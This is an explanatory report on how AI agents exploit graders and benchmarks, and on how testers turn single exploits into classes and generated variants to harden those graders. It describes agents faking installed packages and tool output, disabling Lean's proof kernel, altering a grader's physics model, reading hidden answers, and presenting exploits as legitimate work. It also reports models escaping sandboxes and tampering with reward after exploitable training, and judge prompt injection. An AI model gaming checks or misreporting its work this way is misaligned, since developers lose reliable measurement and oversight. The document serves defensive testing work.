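# Turning single reward exploits into exploit classes and generated test variants

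## What a recorded exploit shows about a grader, and what it leaves out

A grader is whatever turns an AI system's output into a reward or a score. It can be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works correctly), a script that compares an answer with a stored one, a reward model that predicts how much people would like an output, or a language model that marks answers against a list of criteria. Many papers call it a *verifier*. Graders have flaws, some of which let an AI system get full marks without doing the work. Developers who catch this usually patch the grader and move on. A more careful team can also record the case and replay it against later versions of the grader to check that the patch still works. Class-level testing takes more work, because the developers identify the flaw behind the case, generate many other outputs that exploit it, and use the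 whole set to repair the grader.

### What graders do

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe how graders fit into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training a language model. The model attempts a task using a set of allowed actions, such as running code or clicking buttons, and a grader scores each attempt. For a bug fix, the grader runs the project's tests, and for a pivot table, it compares the spreadsheet with a reference copy. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the strategies that scored well more likely. A benchmark also has tasks, actions and a grader, but developers report the scores in a table instead of using them to update the weights. They can use the same environment for training and benchmarking.

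Some common training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes by a trick, the trick is the only thing the algorithm can reinforce on that task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Veritas* that, in self-improving systems, the loop "optimizes the flaw rather than the task". This is usually called *reward hacking*, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good training environment.

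An *exploit* is one concrete output or course of action that earns the reward without accomplishing the task. For measurement, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was cheating. This definition lets people identify exploits without settling what goes on inside a model.

Many exploits are fairly mundane. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to write a script that clones a disk image. An agent (a model that works through a computer in many steps) wrote a script that made a hard link instead, which gives an existing file a second name and copies nothing. The grader checked that the second file existed and that its bytes matched the first, so the hard link passed. In another task, a script for monitoring disks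 ignored the diagnostic data and based its health reports on the disks' names, some of which contained "healthy".

The *weakness* is the property of the grader or its surroundings that lets an exploit succeed. In the cloning task, the grader never tests whether the copy is independent of the original, so any other way of making one file appear under two names would presumably pass too. An *exploit class* is the set of all outputs that succeed through the same weakness, however different they look. A *variant* is a new member of the class that someone produces on purpose, by altering a known exploit or by giving a model the description of the class.

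### One task, three exploits

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give an example of how little a maintainer can learn from one recording. The example is a task from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. A server has to run browser tests and take screenshots at three screen resolutions. The agent must install and configure a virtual display, software that stands in for a monitor, so that the standard query tool lists all three resolutions.

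Agents passed this task in three independent ways without setting up the display. In the first, an agent built empty packages with the names of the required software, so the package manager listed them as installed. In the second, an agent started a dummy process that looked like a real display server in the process list, and left marker files so that the startup script seemed to have worked. In the third, an agent replaced the query tool with a fake that printed the three expected resolutions.

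Suppose the maintainers catch the fake query tool first. They add a check that the tool is the genuine program, which is the patch Zhong and colleagues use as their illustration, and they store the exploit in an *exploit library*, a fixed set of recorded exploits that they replay against each new version of the grader. The other two routes remain open. Here is what the maintainers would see as the grader improves:

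| State of the grader | Fake query tool | Fake packages | Fake process | Replay of a library holding only the fake query tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | accepted | accepted | accepted | 0 of 1 rejected |
| After the patch | rejected | accepted | accepted | 1 of 1 rejected |
| After repair against all three | rejected | rejected | rejected | 1 of 1 rejected |

In the last column, a grader with two known holes gets the same perfect result as a grader with none of the three, so nothing in the replay would prompt anyone to look further. This is called *saturation*. The grader rejects everything in the suite, so the suite no longer separates strong graders from weak ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, makes the same point about tests of AI systems: "An eval at 100% tracks regressions but provides no signal for improvement." An exploit library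 tests the grader instead of the agent, but the same limit applies.

The saturated library is still useful. If someone later rewrites the grader and drops the check on the query tool, the replay will catch it. A library with all three exploits would also have exposed the half-finished repair in the middle row, because the grader would have rejected only one of the three. But the maintainers can only store exploits that somebody has already found, so the recordings can't show whether there is a fourth route through this grader.

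In practice, the response to an exploit is often even narrower. Zhong and colleagues describe the routine as finding an exploit, removing the offending submission, patching only the affected grader and moving on. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks, announced a policy in April 2026 under which an AI judge reviews every passing run and any run that used a loophole scores zero. This protects the leaderboard but does not fix the grader that accepted the run.

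### How common exploitable graders are

The broadest audits of command-line tasks come from one overlapping group of researchers, who have published different counts from what looks like the same material. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tasks from five benchmarks and added an instruction to look for shortcuts that would pass the grader without solving the task. The models could not read the grader's source code. A judging model classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs (75%) as exploits and the rest as legitimate solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

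Zhong and colleagues reported in June 2026 that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were exploitable. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported 409 of 1,860 (22%). For the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count was 13 in the June report and 47 in the October one.

The difference in the totals is easy to clear up. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, the dataset paper behind the audit, note that the five benchmarks overlap: two pairs of them share 88 and 20 tasks. Counting each shared task once turns 1,968 into 1,860. (The June paper had already removed duplicates from its 323, so its rate should really be 17%.)

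The difference in the number of exploitable tasks is harder to explain. Both papers count 238 from SETA, so the difference comes entirely from the other benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the rise in their account of the audit, and new attacks don't seem to be the reason, since both papers report exactly 3,632 exploit runs. Bercovich and colleagues had confirmed 331 exploitable tasks in April. Until someone reconciles these numbers, it seems fair to say that between a sixth and slightly over a fifth of tasks are exploitable. The 53% that the October count implies for Terminal-Bench 2.0 deserves more caution than the other figures.

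All of these figures are lower bounds, because they count only the tasks on which three particular models found an exploit. Zeng and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, against the original graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, again with no hints. Given three attempts per task, it cheated successfully at least once on 87% of them. They had picked those tasks for a different experiment, which required tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly, so the rate doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. It still suggests that the spring audits understate what a current model can find.

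*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often models open a grader's files without being told to cheat. It placed a folder with the reference solution and the grader's tests in each of 89 task environments, with a note saying what the folder held, and logged every access. With the ordinary task prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. Opening the files is not always an attempt to deceive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference implementation and offered to redo the work without it. The log also covers only the planted files, so any other exploits went uncounted.

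Careful human review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues recount how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and discarded 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues also cite a single exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. All three ran their tests inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted whatever results the container produced. A library could store thousands of recorded passes that all come from that one weakness without anyone describing the weakness itself.

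### Exploitable graders in training

An exploit spoils a benchmark's measurement, and in training it can also change the model. The fullest statement on this from a developer is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published on 31 August after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic writes that training environments open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior".

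According to the post, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some environments did include one, and the habit had spread from there to tasks with other graders. By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. That figure covers everything from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and the post gives no breakdown, so it isn't a count of exploitable graders. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags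 as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable, to see how they would affect it. In simulated security evaluations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other simulated systems, and in other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that heavy exposure to exploitable graders can produce dangerous behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a few flawed environments among many sound ones, which is the situation a careful developer faces. Anthropic does not present cheating in training as the sole cause of the incidents. In a later assessment of them, it added that reducing reward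 hacking gets harder as models advance.

### From a recorded exploit to its class

*Terminal Wrench*, the dataset behind the audits, is a large exploit library with 3,632 recorded exploits across 331 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues sort the recordings into eleven categories. The largest, with 2,243 runs, is "hollow implementation", meaning code that passes the tests but contains no real logic. The second largest is "output spoofing", with 1,071 runs in which the agent made up the expected output. These labels describe what the agent did, not what the grader failed to check. Two hollow implementations may pass for unrelated reasons, and a made-up output may pass for the same reason as a replaced program.

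The two papers that draw on these recordings also differ in emphasis. Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits are task-specific and therefore hard to patch, while Zhong and colleagues stress that similar patterns recur across tasks and benchmarks. Both can be right if a particular exploit is specific to one task but many graders share the underlying weakness.

Class-level testing starts from that possibility and has six steps. The first is to *describe* the weakness. For the virtual display, it could be described as the grader taking its evidence from a machine the agent could alter. That description puts all three fakes in one class, while a narrower one ("the grader never checks that the query tool is genuine") excludes the fake packages and the fake process. The next step is to *generate* variants, for instance from a template, which is a description of the class with slots to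 fill. Here the slots would be the piece of evidence to forge and the way to forge it. Somebody then has to *check* the variants, because a generator will also produce attempts that earn nothing and, occasionally, a display that actually works.

Once the developers have a set of real exploits, they *repair* the grader so that it rejects all of them and still accepts honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues automate this with a loop that alternates between an attacking model and a repairing one. The developers can then *compare* the old exploit library with a class-level suite that draws fresh variants each time, to see which still distinguishes better graders from worse ones. Finally, they *decide* whether the class is closed, meaning that no member of it can still earn the reward. They may have an argument that rules out every member, or they may have only a long run of failed attacks, which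 is weaker evidence.

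## Describing the weakness behind an exploit and drawing the boundary of its class

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core, the kernel, does the final checking. In one task of Terminal-Bench 3, a newer edition of the command-line benchmark, an agent has to prove a theorem in an existing Lean project. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent submitted a file that turned on a debugging option to make Lean skip the kernel, then gave an invalid proof of the theorem. The grader ran in a separate environment that the agent couldn't reach. It applied the submitted changes, rebuilt the project from scratch, met no errors and awarded the full reward.

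Rute (2025) had partly anticipated this in *FRO's new verifier*, a thread on the Lean developers' forum, warning that a model might learn that its proof failed only in the kernel and so disable the kernel. Rute thought the habit might be rare enough that nobody would notice it.

The obvious patch, rejecting any submission that mentions the option, treats only one symptom, as Zheng and colleagues point out. But "find the underlying weakness" is a vague instruction, so it helps to break the job into steps.

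### From a recorded run to a membership rule

The first step is to reduce the exploit to the smallest form that still earns the reward, because a recording also contains steps the exploit doesn't need. In the exploit runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through, after a good deal of honest work. The Lean agent had also tried to tamper with a saved build before giving up on the idea. That edit never reached the grader, so it can be left out. This leaves the option and the false proof. The exploit needs both, because the kernel rejects the false proof without the option, and the option does no harm with a real proof.

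The next step is to *find the check* that wrongly accepted what remains. In the Lean case, the grader's final step failed because it took a clean build as evidence of a valid proof, although the isolation held and the rebuild was genuine. Finding the check requires the grader's source code and its own record of the run. A transcript of the agent's actions is a poor guide because it shows what the agent tried, not what the grader responded to. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task, the transcript and the final result, it correctly judged whether a run was an exploit 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

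The next step is to *state the false assumption* behind the check in one sentence. Here it would be "if the project builds, the kernel has checked the proof". The sentence should describe the grader rather than the agent's action, as "the agent disabled the kernel" does, because the weakness existed before any agent exploited it.

The last step is to write a *membership rule*, a sentence for deciding whether a new exploit belongs to the class. A first version might be that a submission belongs if it earns the reward because the project builds without the kernel having checked the target theorem. It helps to test the rule on a few cases straight away. For example, a submission that bypasses the kernel by slipping a fake theorem into Lean's records belongs to the class, but a correct proof of a theorem that the task's author stated wrongly does not, because the kernel checked everything it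 should have.

A useful test of any such rule is to ask whether the exploit would still work if the false assumption were true. Zheng and colleagues' labellers used a version of this test, filing an exploit under an enabling condition only if repairing that condition would have stopped the exploit.

### Grouping by appearance, by behaviour and by broken condition

Grouping exploits by appearance, such as a shared file name, similar code or the same suspicious phrase, is the quickest method, but it works badly because exploits of the same weakness can look very different. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that has a coding agent search a benchmark for flaws and construct a working exploit. Its exploit for SWE-bench Pro takes different forms for Python, Go and JavaScript projects. The three share almost no text, but all of them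 work because the grader takes its results from a container that the submitted code can influence.

Similar-looking outputs can also be produced in quite different ways. In another Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One run did this from the records, while another found the answers in the benchmark's public code repository and converted them to the right format. Both handed in a file of the expected kind and got full marks. An exploit's appearance is also easy to change. One patch in Wang and colleagues' audit deleted fake test programs only below a certain file size, and the next exploit used bigger files.

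Grouping by what the AI system did is more informative. Terminal Wrench labels its runs this way. Its most common labels are "hollow implementation" and "output spoofing", followed by "constraint loophole" (following the task's wording but not its intent, 849 runs), "structural extraction" (reading the grader's source or the answers, 529 runs) and "binary hijacking" (replacing system tools, 428 runs). The rarest is "deceptive rationalization", with 38 runs in which the agent presented the exploit as legitimate work. A run can have several labels, and the average is about 1.8. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly sorts its episodes into six categories. One of them, "sequence manipulation", covers agents that skip required steps and forge evidence that they completed them.

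The drawback is that different behaviours can succeed through one weakness, as the fakes in the virtual-display task showed. Exploits of the same type can also rely on different weaknesses. The hard link and the disk-health script could both count as constraint loopholes, but repairing one grader would not fix the other.

Behavioural labels are still worth keeping for monitoring. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score runs for suspiciousness before and after rewriting the agents' reasoning to remove open talk of hacking. Detection fell most for constraint loopholes and for "algorithmic simplification", where a trivially simple method happens to pass. A monitor is therefore most likely to miss exploits that resemble ordinary work. The labels can also feed a test generator, because they describe things agents have done that the generator can try against a given weakness.

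That leaves grouping by the condition that the grader or its surroundings failed to meet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has the simplest version, with two groups that call for different repairs. Either the reward itself is flawed and somebody has to change what earns it, or the environment is too loose and somebody has to fix its bugs and enforce its unstated rules. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Wang and colleagues go further and derive eight flaw classes from past incidents:

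| Flaw class | The weakness | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| V1 Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the tests in the container that holds the submitted code |
| V2 Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| V3 Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or unsafely interprets submitted data | AgentBench evaluates a submitted answer as Python code |
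| V4 Judge prompt injection | A judging model can mistake the answer for instructions | WebArena inserts answers into the judge's prompt without marking where they begin and end |
| V5 Weak string matching | Loose text comparison accepts wrong answers | WebArena accepts a long answer that merely contains the right word |
| V6 Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips checks or passes by default | MLE-bench doesn't treat a missing score as a failure |
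| V7 Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in the agent's environment |
| V8 Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | An AgentBench container runs with administrator rights |

V1 and V8 describe circumstances that make other flaws worse, rather than failed checks. Wang and colleagues say that V8 rarely breaks a benchmark by itself. A tester who knows only that the agent has administrator rights doesn't yet know what to test.

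BenchShield, which shares two authors with BenchJack, defines seven conditions, called integrity dimensions, that should hold between the agent's work and the score. Hidden material stays hidden from the agent (I1), the agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader (I2), and only declared files pass between the two (I3). The score comes from the grader's own output (I4), and crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs count as failures (I5). Nothing leaks between runs through logs, feedback or leftover files (I6), and a pass reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure (I7). The system's infrastructure can record evidence about the first six, but the seventh requires judgement.

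Zheng and colleagues put two failures in the same dimension only if they break the same boundary condition and need the same evidence and the same repair. A shared point of attack isn't enough. Suppose two exploits use the same results folder. In one, the agent reads answers left there, and in the other, it writes its own score there. The first would show up as a forbidden read, and moving the answers would stop it. The second would show up as a score from a file the agent controlled, and taking the score from somewhere else would stop it.

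If all members of a class need the same evidence, one procedure can confirm whether a new variant belongs. If they also need the same repair, the share of variants that a repaired grader rejects shows how good the repair is. If half the suite depended on a different weakness, a perfect repair of the first would still fail half the tests, and the score would no longer show how good the repair was. The distinction matters in practice because none of the isolation mechanisms that Zheng and colleagues tried helped with mishandled failures or with passes that don't mean what they should.

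Grouping by broken condition suits test generation best because it holds the weakness fixed and lets everything else vary. In the Lean case, the weakness is that the build can succeed without the check. The template's slots are the method of avoiding the check, where in the submission this happens, and the false theorem. A template built from "hollow implementation" would hold the trick fixed and vary the weakness, so most of its outputs would presumably fail against any particular grader. A class defined by the grader's failure also stays usable when a later model tends to use different tricks.

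### Why some weaknesses cover every task

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten well-known agent benchmarks and recorded 219 distinct flaws. The tool built a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit earned the reward on about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, it worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. This is probably because benchmarks use shared code to start the containers, run the tests and collect the results, while each task adds its own files and checks. A mistake in the shared code affects every task that uses it, while a mistake in one task's test usually affects only that task. AgentBench falls in between. Its exploitable flaw was in the component that marks database questions, so it made all 300 of those questions exploitable but none of the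 other kinds.

Wang and colleagues found relatively few isolation failures (V1), but these tended to make every task exploitable at once. Code execution in the grader (V3) and logic gaps (V6) were more numerous and mostly needed a separate exploit for each task. The number of flaws is therefore a bad measure of how much of a benchmark someone can exploit. Fixing twenty faulty tests may barely help if one shared flaw remains.

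A model made the 219 findings by reading code, and the tool marks a finding as unverified until an exploit demonstrates it, so the evidence is much better for the ten exploits than for the full list. The recording format may also exaggerate the split between flaws that affect one task and flaws that affect all tasks. BenchJack writes a line for each affected task, or a single line marked as covering all of them. If those lines were merged imperfectly, a flaw shared by a dozen tasks could look like a dozen separate flaws.

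A weakness can also be in the infrastructure a benchmark runs on. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't write to a protected output folder. It found the service that manages the sandbox, which accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and had that service write the file. The grader rejected the file and the agent earned nothing, but the service doesn't appear in any of the task's files, and every benchmark that uses the same sandbox setup has the same weakness. A class description should therefore name the component at fault. If the component is shared, one set of variants can test it for every task that relies on it. If the fault is in a single task's test, the generator needs that task's details, and the variants will probably be of little use elsewhere.

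### How broad to make the class

The rule suggested earlier for the Lean case was only one possibility. The same exploit can be placed in a narrow, middle or broad class. To belong to any of these classes, a submission must also earn the reward without a valid solution.

| Class | The submission belongs if it ... | What a suite would try | What the suite would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | turns on the option that skips the kernel | the same option, set in different places and in different ways | every other route |
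| Middle | changes any setting that weakens the check | all the options and proof modes that affect checking, alone and together | submitted code that alters Lean from within, and harmful compiled files |
| Broad | contains anything that can alter the grader | settings, code that runs during the build, redefined keywords, compiled files | wrongly stated theorems, and graders that treat a crash as a pass |

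Rute's thread lists several exploits outside the narrow class, which a grader that bans only the one option still has to handle. They include changing the meaning of notation in a theorem, abusing a mode in which Lean trusts compiled code, redefining keywords, adding fake theorems, crashing Lean so that it never records the theorem, and exploiting a bug in the command that lists a proof's assumptions.

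The compiled-code mode is a borderline case for the middle rule. It is a legitimate feature, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that specific uses inside honest tools are generally trustworthy. It also warns that general use can produce invalid proofs wherever the compiled code and the kernel disagree. Whether the mode counts as a "setting that weakens the check" depends on what the grader is supposed to check. If the task requires a proof that the kernel has verified in full, the mode belongs in the class. The class description has to specify whether the task requires this before anyone generates variants, or half the suite may be proofs that the benchmark's maintainers would accept.

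The broad class also includes exploits outside Lean. In another run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to write a program that produced walking, jumping and running motions for a simulated robot. When the grader ran the program, the program rewrote the grader's robot model so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which let almost any motion pass the physics checks. The setting is different and there is no proof involved, but in both cases the submitted content changed what was supposed to be used to judge it.

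At this level, small changes in wording can change which exploits a class includes. In a third run, the agent had to submit a program for marking maths answers. Its program looked inside the running grader for the expected verdict and returned it. The program altered nothing in the grader, so the broad rule in the table excludes this exploit. Changing "alter" to "alter or inspect" would include it, but the class would then need a second, different repair, because a grader can be safe from changes and still reveal its answers. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, this exploit belongs in a class of its own.

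Another problem with broad classes is that they are easier to name than to test. Part of BenchShield reads a task's files and predicts how an agent could exploit the task. On Terminal-Bench 3, it identified the right dimension for 80% of the weaknesses that real exploits had used, but the exact route for only 43%. Someone generating variants needs the route, because a broad description such as "the agent can influence the grader" is often true but gives them almost nothing to work with.

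Software security has long faced the same choice of how specifically to describe a weakness. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration arranges more than 900 types of weakness on four levels, from very abstract to tied to a particular technology. MITRE advises people who record the root cause of a vulnerability to use the two most specific levels whenever possible. That advice suits a catalogue that engineers consult to fix vulnerabilities, but a test generator should also reach exploits that nobody has recorded, and a class that fits the known exploit too closely will miss them.

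For the Lean case, the middle class is probably the best one to generate test variants from. Lean's options form a list that somebody can work through, so a suite can cover them fairly completely, and a failure points to something specific. The narrow class is worth keeping as a regression test. The broad class best describes what went wrong, but a suite can only sample it, and for this class changing the design may do more than adding attacks. The Lean manual's strictest procedure builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks it outside the sandbox against a trusted copy of the theorem. Henrik Böving, who developed the tool for this, told Rute that it rules out skipping the kernel, redefining keywords and changing notation by construction.

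Even then, the Lean Language Reference lists what people still have to trust: Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the comparison tool, the sandbox and the trusted statement itself. The trusted statement may cause the most trouble in practice. Rute expected it to contain mistakes often, and a correct proof of a misstated theorem falls outside all three classes.

### Exploits that depend on several weaknesses

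The Lean exploit required two weaknesses. The file that the agent was allowed to submit contained the checker's configuration, and the grader accepted that file without restricting its contents. In BenchShield's terms, the exploit breaks I2 and I3, and leaves a gap at I7 because a clean build no longer meant that the proof was valid.

Exploits often combine two weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, found exploits or attempted exploits in 314 of them (69%), and divided these into 419 episodes. The 69% doesn't estimate the rate for agents in general, because the runs were selected and include exploits that somebody had asked for. In 110 episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and reached the outcome through another. In the most frequent combination, with 24 episodes, the agent entered through control over something the grader trusted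 and reached the outcome through a score from an untrusted source. Another 21 episodes began in the same way but ended with the grader treating a failure as a pass.

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* distinguishes two arrangements of weaknesses. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at once, and MITRE notes that removing any of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. This makes a particular exploit easier to stop, but the test afterwards harder to interpret. Suppose the maintainers repair the way their grader reads scores. The recorded exploit now fails, and so does every variant that ends the same way. But the agent can still control something the grader trusts, and the 21 episodes suggest what it might exploit next.

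The safest approach is to write a separate class for each weakness and record the exploit under all of them. A generator can then hold one weakness fixed and vary the others. In the example above, it would keep the agent's control over trusted files and try both the forged score and the mishandled crash as endings. A class named only after the place where the reward appeared would usually leave out the weakness that let the agent in. In the corpus, untrusted scores and mishandled failures were the last weakness in the chain in 77 cases and the first in only 5.

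### Disagreements and missing categories

People who label exploits don't always agree with each other, or even with themselves. Wang and colleagues classify one SWE-bench Verified exploit in three different ways. The exploit submits a file that the testing software loads automatically and that turns every result into a pass. Their summary table puts it under trusting untrusted output (V7), their list of examples under isolation failure (V1), and their detailed account under both logic gaps (V6) and untrusted output (V7). Each label is defensible because the submitted code shares an environment with the tests (V1), the grader accepts the results without checking them (V7), and its log-reading code has logic gaps (V6).

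This disagreement does little harm if every weakness has its own class, since the exploit can go into several. It is more serious when labellers disagree about whether something is an exploit. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses two detection methods that use different evidence and can contradict each other. One gives GPT-4o the problem and the final code but not the agent's actions. The study also labels acts rather than outcomes, so an agent that edited the tests and then produced a correct answer counts as having hacked the reward. That makes sense for judging whether an agent obeyed a policy. For testing a grader, such a run isn't an exploit, because the agent accomplished the task. But it shows that the agent could edit the tests, which a tester can use to build a real exploit.

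Three people independently reviewed every record in Zheng and colleagues' corpus and then resolved their disagreements. The paper's text omits the promised figure for how often they agreed beforehand, which would show how well the rules work when other people apply them. A team writing its own rule can test this with little effort by asking two people to apply it to exploits that neither of them used in writing it. If they disagree about which exploits belong to the class, the wording needs work before it is used to generate variants, or the variants will carry the same ambiguity.

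Alongside the seven dimensions, the BenchShield labellers had a more detailed list of enabling conditions, such as "the agent can write to a file that the grader relies on". They could not match 43% of cases to any condition on the list. About half of their notes on these cases described attempts that relied on something the grader never used, so there may have been no weakness to name. Another fifth, which would be around 35 episodes, described a pattern missing from the list, in which the grader loaded a submitted file in a format that can run code as it loads, such as Python's "pickle" format for saved objects.

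BenchJack already covered this pattern, since its instructions for finding code execution in the grader (V3) list loading submitted pickle files as a warning sign. BenchShield's broader dimensions could include it too, and Zheng and colleagues propose adding it as a condition related to I3. The gap was therefore in the detailed list, which is also the part a generator would need. Wang and colleagues checked that their eight classes covered every incident they had reviewed, but they had derived the classes from those same incidents, so the check is weak evidence that the classes will cover new ones.

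The same weakness occurs in Lean. One of its checking tools reads compiled proof files without validating their format, and the manual warns that an attacker could exploit this with a malformed file. In January 2026, a reply to Hanson (2026) on the developers' forum warned that importing such files without validation "can and will go wrong". A list organised by file type or programming language would separate pickle files from compiled proofs, but the rule "the grader loads a submitted file in a way that lets the file take control" covers both. A team can find such patterns only if its labellers may answer "none of these" and somebody regularly reads the cases they label that way.

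## Generating variants from a class: templates, mutation, search and model-written cases

Testers can use a membership rule to decide whether an exploit belongs to a class, but they still need exploits to apply it to. They can fill in a template, alter a run they already have, run a search guided by the grader's verdicts, or ask a language model to write new cases. Much of this comes from software engineering. In *mutation testing*, programmers put small faults into working code and count how many the tests catch. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. A fuzzer for a grader would instead keep wrong outputs that earn a reward.

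| Generator | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | a class description with slots, and values for each slot | every combination of the values, already labelled right or wrong | many outputs that differ only in wording |
| Mutation | a recorded exploit or a correct solution, and a list of edits | edited copies | edits that do no harm, or that lose the weakness |
| Feedback search | starting cases and the grader's verdicts | cases that the grader wrongly accepts | endless copies of the easiest exploit |
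| Language model | a class description in prose | complete and varied cases | plausible cases that earn nothing or belong to another class |

### Filling the slots of a template

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built a mathematics grader with a flaw simple enough to work through by hand. The grader takes the first number in the text and compares it with the stored answer. The false assumption is that the first number is the writer's intended answer.

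To make a template, the tester keeps whatever the weakness needs and turns the rest into slots. Here the correct number has to come first. The words around it can vary, and so can the final answer, as long as the output as a whole doesn't give the correct one. For a sum whose answer is 42, the template could be:

> [a phrase in which 42 is the first number] + [a final answer that is wrong, missing or contradictory]

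The table shows five variants from this template, followed by a near miss in the last row. The outputs are illustrative, but the checks and their order are Ray's.

| Output | Original grader | Marked final answer required | Contradictions rejected | Numbers compared strictly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42 looks tempting but is wrong. Final answer: 50" | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| "I used the method on page 42. Final answer: 50" | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
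| "It might be 42, but I can't decide." | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| "42, 50 or 60." | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| "Final answer: 42. Final answer: 50" | accepted | depends on which answer it reads | rejected | rejected |
| "Final answer: 42.01" | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |

The near miss, 42.01, falls outside the class. It would have passed even if the grader had read only the marked answer, because the grader also compares numbers too loosely. That separate weakness needs its own template.

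Ray's counts are consistent with this. Of 120 wrong answers, the original grader accepted 100. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, rejecting contradictory answers left it at 28, and comparing numbers strictly brought it to 0. The 28 were presumably near misses like 42.01, since the strict comparison removed all of them. If so, the first repair stopped every generated member of its own class, although the totals make it look only 72% effective. The contradiction check may still be worth keeping, because its lack of effect means only that it could catch none of the 28 remaining outputs.

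Variants generated from a template are already labelled. The tester chose both the correct number and the bad ending, so nobody has to work out afterwards whether the output deserved the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) applies the same method to language-model graders, filling in 13 patterns of bad answer for each of 471 maths problems.

However, a template varies only what its author thought to make a slot. The outputs about the tempting guess and the page number look different, but the grader makes the same mistake on both. The example also shows that some classes matter less than their error rates suggest. To exploit this grader, a model has to come up with 42 and put it first, so the flaw mostly rewards muddled answers from models that could find the correct answer.

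### What templates found in planted and existing flaws

The mathematics grader was one of three that Ray wrote with deliberate bugs, each paired with a stricter version. The tasks were simple arithmetic, tool calls and short Python functions, such as one that reverses a string. A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software, here to schedule an event, send an email or run a search. The buggy tool-call grader checked that the required fields were present but ignored the tool's name and the values. The buggy code grader ran only the tests that the model could see, and also accepted a program that just printed the expected text.

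A script generated outputs from templates, and both graders in each pair marked all of them. Ray repeated this with ten random seeds and calculated the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts:

| Task | Outputs per run | Of which wrong | Buggy grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0.000 |
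| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0.000 |

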